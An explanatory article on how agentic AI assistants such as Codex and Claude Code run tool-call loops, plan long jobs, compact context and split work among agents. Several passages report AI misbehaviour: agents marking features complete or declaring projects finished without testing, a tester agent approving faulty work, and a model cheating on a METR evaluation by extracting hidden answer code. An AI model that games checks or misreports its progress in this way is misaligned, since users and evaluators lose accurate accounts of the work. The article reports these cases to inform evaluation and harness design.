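# Agentic loops in deployed AI assistants: planning, parallel work, self-checking and asking for help

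## What is an agentic loop, and how does it differ from a chat exchange?

An agentic loop is a program in which a language model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the model chooses no further action. AI assistants that do work for a person run on such loops. Two prominent examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both are mainly coding assistants, though Claude Code can help with anything a person can do from a command line, including writing documents and researching a topic. The first AI programming assistants mostly answered questions or produced snippets of code, as Valente (2026) notes in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*. A coding agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if the tests fail.

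A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so an agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that runs its actions, manages the text it works from and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model requests an action by writing a tool call, a structured request that names one of the available tools and fills in the details, for instance the tool `shell` with the command `npm test`. The harness then determines whether the action runs.

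### One turn of Codex

Suppose a user working on a small invoicing program types "fix the failing date test in this project" into Codex. The user does not know that the bug is in a function that adds one month to a date. Given 31 January 2026, the test expects 28 February, but the function returns 3 March because JavaScript counts 31 February as three days past the 28th.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how Codex handles such a request. Codex first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will work from. The user's eight words are a tiny part of it. Codex puts several items before them, including general instructions for the particular model, definitions of the tools (a shell for running commands, a tool for keeping a plan, web search, anything the user has connected), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission,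 any standing instructions for the project, and the name of the current folder. Each item has a role, which determines how much weight the model should give it. From highest priority to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

OpenAI's server converts all this into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model takes in and puts out, and the model generates a response. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model generates a response with no tool call, which is its message to the user.

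For the date test, the sequence might be:

| The model's response | What the harness sends back | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Run `npm test` | 41 tests pass; one fails, expecting 28 February and getting 3 March | The command and its status, perhaps after a question asking whether Codex may run it |
| Search the project for `addMonth` | Two files use it, `dates.js` and `invoices.js` | The search command |
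| Read `dates.js` and its test file | The text of both files | The names of the files |
| Edit `addMonth` so that it stops at the last day of the month | Confirmation that the file has changed | A diff, which marks the lines removed and added |
| Run `npm test` again | All 42 tests pass | The command and its status |
| A message with no tool call | Nothing | "I fixed month-end dates in `addMonth`. All 42 tests pass." |

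That makes six responses, five tool calls and one changed file. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists nearly the same steps for a request to fix failing tests. Real jobs often take more steps. Yu and Nathan (2026) say a Codex bug fix can take dozens of requests to the model, in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, and Bolin says there can be hundreds of tool calls between one user message and the reply.

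The program that displays the loop determines how much of the right-hand column a user sees. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) describes how Codex sends each step as a separate event, with a start, optional partial updates and an end, so that a code editor can show progress as it happens. If a command needs approval, the work pauses until the user allows or refuses it. The browser version of Codex runs on a remote machine and keeps going if the user closes the tab; a new session can reconnect later and catch up. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, developers who build Claude Code's loop into their own products can choose to show only the end result, in which case users would see only the last row of the table.

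OpenAI's engineers call everything from the user's message to the agent's closing message one turn. Anthropic's developer documentation uses the same word for a single round trip between model and tools, and by that count the date test took six turns. OpenAI's meaning is closer to what a user experiences, since the turn ends when control returns to the user. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results on one task, and it can cover several turns. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram, gets one, and starts a second turn by writing back that it is missing the bike shed.

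This cycle does not verify that the job is done. The turn ends when the model writes a message instead of another tool call, and that message may be a question to the user. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary Claude Code turn stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context. In the date example, the model chose to run the tests a second time. If it had skipped that step and announced success after the edit, the basic loop would have ended in the same way.

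### The growing prompt

The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the history each time. The prompt for the sixth response in the table includes all five earlier calls and their results, including the full text of both files. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each round adds *k*, the harness sends *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* requests. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per round, fifty requests total 2.95 million tokens, although the last prompt has only 108,000.

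Bolin acknowledges that the data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, but caching limits the computation needed. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the server can reuse its earlier computation on that part, and the model's work then grows roughly in proportion to the conversation's length. An early version of Codex lost this benefit because it listed some connected tools in an inconsistent order. To keep the earlier text unchanged, Codex adds a note at the end when a user changes folder or approval settings partway through. Since Bolin wrote, OpenAI has also reduced the resending with *WebSocket mode*, which keeps the connection open and transmits only what is new at each step. This made runs with twenty or more tool calls up to roughly 40% faster.

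Caching doesn't help with the other limit, the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. A turn with hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Before that happens, the harness uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter version so the work can continue. In early versions of Codex, the user started compaction by typing a command, and the model wrote a summary. By January 2026, Codex compacted the conversation automatically once it passed a set length, and part of the replacement was an encrypted item representing the model's understanding of the conversation so far. OpenAI's server can now also compact the history during an ordinary request.

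Anthropic warns that when Claude Code compacts a conversation, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early on. The date test is too short for this to matter, but if the same user had opened a long session by asking the agent not to change the invoice numbering, that request could be missing from the model's context hours later. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file called CLAUDE.md, which the harness includes in every request.

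### Fixed workflows and agents

A programmer could automate the date test fix without an agent. A script would run the tests, send the model the error and the file the error points to, ask for a corrected version, save it and run the tests again. It would stop after three tries. The model still writes the fix, but the programmer has set the order of the steps in advance. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Schluntz and Zhang call such a system a workflow and reserve "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use.

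The script works as long as the error points to the right file. If the error points to the test file but the fault is in `dates.js`, a workflow with no search step gets stuck or wrongly changes the test. An agent can search for the fault, but nobody knows beforehand how many steps it will take or which ones. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for tasks that split cleanly into known parts, such as writing an outline, checking it against some criteria and then writing the document. They reserve agents for open-ended problems and warn of higher costs and of errors that compound from one step to the next.

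In practice the two overlap. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared thirteen open-source coding agents and found control schemes ranging from fixed pipelines to tree search, in which the program explores several possible continuations. Eleven of the thirteen combined more than one scheme. Aider, an older open-source assistant, falls in between. The model proposes edits, then the program checks the code by a fixed procedure and returns any errors to the model for another attempt, at most three times by default. Giving the model more freedom does not always improve results. Barbaste and colleagues point to an earlier system, Agentless, whose fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating was competitive with agent loops on a benchmark of real software issues.

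### From ReAct to current harnesses

The practice of alternating reasoning with action goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave a language model a few worked examples of written thoughts alternating with actions and their results, then had it work through new tasks the same way. With only one or two examples, the model beat specially trained systems by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed such gains to the close resemblance between the examples and the test tasks. Even so, all eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined use some version of the pattern.

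The 2022 model wrote its actions as plain text, whereas Codex sends the model machine-readable tool definitions and receives structured tool calls. The loop itself has stayed small. Valente built a teaching agent called Ark whose loop takes up 18 lines of code. It starts with an empty memory and asks the model for its next tool request. If the request is "finish", the loop returns the answer. Otherwise it runs the tool, records the output and repeats, up to a maximum number of rounds. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines, gives the model a single tool, the command line. Its reported scores on real software issues are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the models differ. Codex, by contrast, had grown to about 1.1 million lines by July 2026. According to Barbaste and colleagues, most of the bulk in production systems is for safety, user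 experience and ways of adding features, and little of it is for completing the task.

Some of that extra code handles a failure that Yao and colleagues had already seen, in which the model gets stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Google's Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls, and after three, OpenCode, an open-source agent, asks the user what to do. Barbaste and colleagues found no detector for this repetition in Codex. Limits on the loop's length also differ. Gemini CLI stops at 100 rounds by default, while the loop Anthropic offers developers has no cap on rounds or spending unless the developer sets one.

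Some developers now put a second loop around the first, using a program that starts an agent, checks the result and prompts it again without a person writing the next message. The name "loop engineering" began to circulate for such programs in June 2026. OpenHands, another open-source agent, has a feature like this, in which a model judges each finished run and either ends the job or prompts the agent to continue.

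### What is different from chat

If the user takes the date test to a plain chatbot with no tools, the user has to do the harness's job. The user runs the test, copies the error into the chat, reads the suggested function, pastes it into `dates.js` and runs the test again. If the suggestion contains a second mistake, such as a renamed function that `invoices.js` still calls by its old name, the program is unharmed until the user pastes it in, because a chat reply has no effect until a person reads it and uses it.

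In its version, the agent made five tool calls before replying to the user, so its reply described work it had already done, including a change to `dates.js`. Bolin says that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that the message signals the end of the turn.

A user can step in earlier. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call, and a correction typed during the work reaches the model as soon as the current calls finish. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edits, but these copies cannot reverse changes to a remote database or a deployment. But unless a permission prompt stops it, the loop continues whether or not anyone is watching.

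Some agentic loops don't change anything as they run. Ark's tools only list, read and search files and run tests, and the model submits its proposed changes as a single patch at the end. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes without editing the source files. The difference from chat therefore depends less on the loop than on which tools the harness supplies and which it runs without asking for approval. An agent that can edit files and run commands without approval may act hundreds of times before anyone reads its output.

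## How do assistants plan and keep track of work that takes many steps?

The date test needed five tool calls, and the agent could choose each one based on what it had just read. A longer job needs a record of the agent's plan and progress. Suppose the same user asks for invoices in several currencies. The agent would have to change the stored prices, the invoice form, the monthly totals, the PDF layout and the tests. An early choice, such as whether to save the exchange rate with each invoice, constrains much of the later work, and the agent may fill its context window before it finishes.

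### Planning designs

An agent can write a full plan before carrying it out. This takes a lot of reading and writing at the start, but the user can correct the plan before the agent changes any files. A plan can also keep the agent from doing too little. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications, in which a planner agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Without the planner, the agent that wrote the code started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

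A full plan fails when it rests on a false assumption. If the currency plan assumes that every price passes through one function, and the agent discovers at step 40 that the PDF code does its own arithmetic, much of the remaining plan may be wrong. Anthropic's engineer worried that mistakes in a detailed specification would cause further mistakes in the code, and so instructed the planner to describe the product and the high-level design and leave the technical details to the agent that builds it.

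At the other extreme, the agent plans one step at a time, as in the ReAct pattern. This suits debugging because there is no plan to go out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its typical multi-hour task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as one where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. But at every step, the model must work out its direction again from a growing history. Each step can be sensible while the job as a whole drifts off course or ends up doing less than the user wanted.

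Most long-running agents now start with a rough plan and fill it in or change it as results arrive. For example, the first version of Anthropic's application harness was asked to build a program for making retro video games. The planner turned the one-sentence request into 16 features spread over ten stages, called sprints. Before each sprint, the building agent and a separate testing agent agreed on what would count as done. They wrote 27 criteria for the level editor alone. They settled the details of each part only when they reached it and could see how the earlier parts had turned out.

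The engineer could play the resulting game. A single agent given the same sentence produced a game whose characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. However, the full harness cost over 20 times as much. It also added sprints and a tester as well as a planner, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from planning.

Revising a plan doesn't always improve the work. In related experiments on web design, the same engineer told the agent to decide after each critique whether to refine its design or start again with a different one. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. For a fictional Dutch art museum, the agent threw out its design in the tenth round and rebuilt the site as a 3D gallery that visitors walk through. Later versions were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run, so an agent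 that revises freely needs saved versions to go back to.

How much planning structure helps also depends on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the engineer kept the planner but removed the sprints, because the newer model could keep a long build coherent without them. *Unhobbling agent harnesses* (Martin, 2026) argues that a fixed order of steps can stop a newer model from finding a better route. For models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with each request, with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. One old rule was to avoid comments in code by default, which was wrong for projects with detailed documentation in their comments. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and coding evaluations may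 not show how the shorter prompt affects a job that runs for days.

### Planning modes, task lists and progress files

Claude Code's read-only planning mode uses the full-plan design. The user accepts the proposed changes or sends them back before the agent edits anything. In the currency job, this is when the user can most easily add that old invoices must keep their original exchange rates. The safeguard works only if the user reads the plan closely enough to notice that this requirement is missing.

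An approved plan also limits what the agent should do afterwards. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes an instruction developers can use to tell the model to stay within the user's request or approved plan, and not to quietly narrow, widen or replace it. Without such an instruction, Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code or adds more test files than the job warrants.

A task list is a lighter way to keep track of work. With Codex's planning tool, the model writes a few short steps and marks each one as pending, in progress or completed. Every update uses some tokens, but it repeats the remaining steps in the newest part of the prompt. Without it, the only statement of the job might be tens of thousands of tokens back. The user can also follow the list. However, the list is the model's own account of its progress, and a step marked as completed may contain an error.

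Task lists of this kind are stored in the conversation, so a job that outlasts the context window needs notes somewhere else. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a design for jobs that take hours or days. An outside summary with the same title lists the failures that prompted it. Some agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. Agents in later sessions, which began with no memory of the earlier ones, saw a lot of existing work and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

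The design starts with an initialiser, an agent that turns the request into files before any coding begins. According to a 2026 conference write-up by AI Engineer, these include:

- a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests
- a progress file
- a start-up script
- a repository in Git, the standard tool for recording and undoing changes to code

For the currency job, one entry might be "a PDF invoice in euros shows the euro sign", with its flag set to false. Every later session begins by finding the project folder and reading the progress file, then works on one feature at a time and leaves updated files for the next session. A new agent can see that 9 of 14 features pass instead of guessing from the amount of code.

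Anthropic stored the feature list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown, the looser format used for most notes. However, an agent can still make a bad edit, such as setting a flag to true without running the test. This misleads every later session, and the mistake survives compaction because it is in a file.

### How small errors add up

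Long jobs give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability *e*, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the job. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1%, an agent gets through 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do damage, the chance that a step leaves an error behind falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *r*). Repairing 80% of errors reduces a 1% chance to 0.2%, which makes the chance of completing 100 steps with no unrepaired errors about 82% (0.998<sup>100</sup>).

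| Number of steps | Success with no repair | Success with 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |

An agent that repairs four out of five of its errors can complete five times as many steps with the same chance of success. Without repairs, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right to finish 100 steps 99% of the time.

Real steps are not independent, which can make the result better or worse than if they were. Many errors share a cause. If 100 jobs of 100 steps each contain 100 errors in total, and the errors fall at random, about 63 of the jobs contain at least one. If the errors instead come in groups of ten, because each misreading of the request spoils ten steps, at most ten jobs contain an error. But the errors in a bad job are then consistent with one another. An agent that stores prices in the wrong unit will probably write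 tests that use the same wrong unit, and those tests will pass.

The error rate may also change during the job. Anthropic's engineer found that models tend to lose coherence as the context window fills. If the error rate is 1% for the first 50 steps and 3% for the next 50, the chance of an error-free run is 13%, compared with 37% if the rate stays at 1%. Many errors are harmless, though. For example, if an agent misspells a name in a search and finds nothing, it searches again.

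Some tasks are beyond a given model. METR found that, on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run were a fair coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times. If a task is in the group that always failed, retrying it with the same model and plan is unlikely to help.

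### METR's task-length estimates

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so the horizon does not measure how long an agent works.

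To measure a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score.

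Estimates of how long a task AI models can finish, measured by the time a person would need, rose quickly during 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, then published its newest estimates on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

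The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks at the time. In January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks in its set were eight hours or longer, and it had measured human times for only five of those. By May, METR was describing measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on that set. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

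The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for these systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

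Some models also cheat. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such runs.

An assistant fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, even if that horizon is measured perfectly. A March 2026 note by METR gives a formula for other success rates. If *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon for a success rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>. For illustration, if the 50% horizon is 12 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours and the 99% horizon is about 7 minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks and a few broken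 tasks would distort them.

Ordinary work is harder in other ways. METR's tasks are for someone with little background, such as a new hire, and the instructions contain what the person needs. The currency job depends on unwritten knowledge, such as which customers object to changes in the invoice layout. METR's November update included some work that requires judgment, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

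Data from inside AI companies suggests that models handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than METR-style time horizons imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared those horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of early September, the METR-style horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's was roughly 12 minutes. METR did not measure the longer horizons, which were extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a gap of that size would be hard to explain by extrapolation error alone, and it fits the other evidence that clean, checkable tasks overstate what models can do.

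### Forgotten instructions and refuted plans

A compaction summary can leave out an early instruction or make it less precise. For example, "Do not change the invoice numbering" might become "keep the invoice numbering consistent", and an agent could then renumber every invoice under a new, consistent scheme.

Anthropic advises developers whose own software compacts the conversation to tell Fable 5.1 what the summary must keep. The suggested instruction covers exactly what the user asked for or ruled out, problems and how the agent solved them, approaches it rejected and why, the current state of the work, and anything still open. The model should stay close to the user's own words but can shorten its own reasoning much more. The summary should include rejected approaches because an agent that forgets why it abandoned one may try it again. The instructions for compaction on Anthropic's servers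 already cover these things.

Waiting longer before compacting also helps. Reading cached text with Fable 5.1 costs $0.25 per million tokens, so rereading a 100,000-token history costs 2.5 cents. Anthropic says compacting early to save money can be the wrong choice. It gives no figure for how often summaries lose an instruction, so developers have to test this on their own tasks.

There is less evidence about agents that stick to a plan after it has been refuted, and most of it is indirect. One sign of the problem is that Anthropic also suggests instructing Fable 5.1 to check, before it restarts a service, deletes something or changes a configuration, that the evidence supports that specific action. A symptom that looks like a known failure may have a different cause. In the game-maker project, the testing agent at first found real faults, then talked itself into approving the work anyway.

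An approved plan could make this worse. Under Anthropic's suggested wording, a model that sees a real problem with the task should mention it in a sentence or two and keep building under stated assumptions. That is reasonable when the user is reading along. But if the agent discovers the separate PDF arithmetic overnight, while the user is away, the warning may be one line in a long record, followed by six hours of work on a plan that may be wrong.

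### Stopping early

An agent can also stop too soon, even if everything it has done is correct. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to the model released in November 2026, says that the model sometimes ends a turn before a long task is done. It may list what remains, offer to continue, or give up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort, two of the settings that control how much the model thinks and how many tokens it uses. Anthropic recommends high effort for long unattended runs, and suggests planning at medium and raising the setting when the long part begins.

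Fable 5.1 similarly tended to describe its next step without taking it, or to ask permission for something the user had already requested. If the agent writes "Next, I'll update the PDF layout" without making a tool call, the turn ends and the layout doesn't change until the user replies. That delay is a few seconds in pair programming, but it can last all night if the user left the job running overnight.

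Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, stopped for a different reason. It would wrap up its work as it approached what it estimated to be the end of its context window, a behaviour that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so Anthropic's engineers used context resets, in which the harness cleared the context window and started a new agent with a written handoff. Resets added delay and cost, and the new agent had only the information in the handoff. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the behaviour, and the game-maker harness went back to compaction.

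Developers can counter early stopping with tools outside the model, such as Claude Code's `/goal` feature, which can check at the end of a run whether the work is complete, or by changing the model's instructions. In its suggested text for Fable 5.1, Anthropic first tells the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions during the task, and says this opening sentence has much of the effect. It then tells the model to check its last paragraph before ending a turn, and to do the work immediately if that paragraph is a plan or a promise. Anthropic notes that, as a side effect, the model may become less likely to ask when a request is ambiguous.

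## When does splitting a task among several agents help?

The user could also give the currency job to several agents at once. One might change the invoice form while another rewrites the PDF layout and a third updates the monthly totals. This works well only if the agents can do their parts without knowing much about one another's decisions. If the PDF agent treats stored prices as cents and the totals agent treats them as euros, each part can pass its own tests and the finished invoices will still be wrong.

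### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to run several independent copies of the same agent. Each works in its own context window, with the whole request and its own copy of the project, and cannot see what the others do. When they finish, a program or a person picks one result, such as the version that passes the most tests. If each agent succeeds with probability *p* and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of *k* agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Five agents with a 30% chance each would have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Running more agents helps only if the model is capable of the task and the program or person choosing can recognise a good result.

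When a lead agent works with subagents, the user deals only with the lead. The lead divides the job and writes instructions for each part. The harness starts a subagent for each part in a fresh context window, which contains the subagent's instructions and whatever it reads along the way. The subagent runs its own loop and returns a report. The lead combines the reports, or starts more subagents if something is missing. Its own context contains the user's request, the plan and the reports.

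Delegating a subtask to a subagent keeps the lead agent's context short. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, but a subagent can read it and return the 50 to 100 tokens that the lead agent needs. However, the subagent lacks any context that the lead agent leaves out. If the user asked to keep the invoice numbering unchanged and the lead agent does not pass this on, the subagent may change it.

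Members of an agent team share a task list and can message one another directly. Each member claims a task so that no other agent takes it, works on it in its own context window, marks it as done and claims another. If one agent decides to store prices in cents, it can tell the PDF agent immediately. Members combine their work as they go, often in a shared codebase, as 16 agents did in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. No context window contains the whole job, and every member spends tokens reading the shared list, messages and files. Agents also cope less well with long-lived peers than with helpers that take an instruction and return a result, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

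### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude's Research feature uses a lead agent and subagents to answer questions from the web and the user's connected documents. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside the context window, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The subagents search in parallel and adjust their queries according to what they find. Once all of them have reported, the lead agent decides whether to start more. Finally, a citation agent searches the documents for the passage that supports each claim in the finished report.

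On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, which could mean, for example, a rise from 40% to 76%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Agents can research these companies separately, since knowing who sits on Apple's board does not help an agent find Microsoft's. The subagents found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

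The system also used much more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

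### How much of the gain is extra computation?

The 80% figure is a correlation. Performance rose with token use, but the figure doesn't show how well a single agent would have done if it had used as many tokens as a whole team.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with five multi-agent designs on questions that required several facts in sequence. They gave every system the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. The margins were narrow. At 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% and the best multi-agent design, a debate between two agents, averaged 38%.

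Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let *C* be everything in a single agent's context, *Y* the correct answer, and *M* a message that one agent writes from *C* for another. The message cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does, so *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent with *C* could write *M* itself and answer from that, so the best possible single agent does at least as well as one that sees only the message.

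However, real models do not use long contexts perfectly. If most of the context is irrelevant, a short message with the important facts may be more useful than the full text, and Tran and Kiela predict that several agents can then match or outperform a single agent. They also assume that one agent already has *C*. In a large search, subagents can together read more than one context window can hold, so no single agent has *C*.

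Communication between agents can also help beyond what extra computation alone explains. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents play unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The teams had no leader or assigned roles. Each agent declared an approach that differed from those already taken and posted its findings to a shared log. It was supposed to adopt another agent's approach only if the results were clearly better.

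Teams of five completed the games in 8.0% of trials, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent copies. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens, so extra computation could explain some of the gap. But matching the teams took 33 independent copies and 4.9 times the teams' tokens. On one game, the team succeeded 65% of the time, while a single agent with the whole team's action budget did not get above 10%. All of the five-agent teams' completions came from four of the 25 games.

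In another task, packing irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle, the agents built on one another's work. One agent proposed in a message that each piece be placed where it would touch as many filled squares as possible, but its program was too slow for this to improve the score much. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message alone and made it faster. A third extended it to count contact with the rectangle's walls. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents given the same three hours.

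Teams of agents that share their discoveries need enough budget to make some, and a way to tell which ones are worth adopting. In the puzzle games, independent copies were ahead of teams until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Five agents sharing one agent's action budget did worse than a single agent. Teams of two also failed to beat two independent copies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose command-line tasks may not give feedback that shows which partial solution is better.

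A user who wants a better result can pay for a team of agents or for more thinking by one agent. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared these options by having each system build 50 web applications from written specifications. Each team had a lead agent that could run up to five subagents at once. The score is the share of an application's tests that passed.

| Model and effort setting | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost per application, one agent | Cost per application, team | Median minutes, one agent | Median minutes, team |
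|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

Only the first of the four differences in score was statistically significant. Raising a single GPT-6 Sol agent to maximum effort improved its score more than using a medium-effort team did, but cost 1.6 times as much as the team and took about three times as long. At maximum effort, an Opus team cost about five times as much as a single Opus agent. Most of the extra money went on rereading. Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Opus's teams were also slower, because the lead usually wrote a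 shared contract for how the parts would fit together and then started builders and testers in successive groups.

### Tasks that split well and tasks that don't

The effect of using a team of agents varies widely between tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and nine models, for a total of 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had equal computing budgets. On average, teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from an 80.8% improvement for a team with a lead agent on financial analysis to a 70% decline for a team of independent agents on a planning task.

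In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another could read company filings and a third could assess the effect on operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. The planning task was set in the game Minecraft, where making a wall took three steps: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which took no time to look up, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents took tokens that a single agent could have used for the task.

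Independent agents had the lowest average success rate in this study, 37.0% compared with 46.6% for a single agent. The program joined all their outputs together, including the mistakes, instead of selecting the best one. If each agent has a full budget and a reliable test selects the best output, running more agents cannot lower the expected score.

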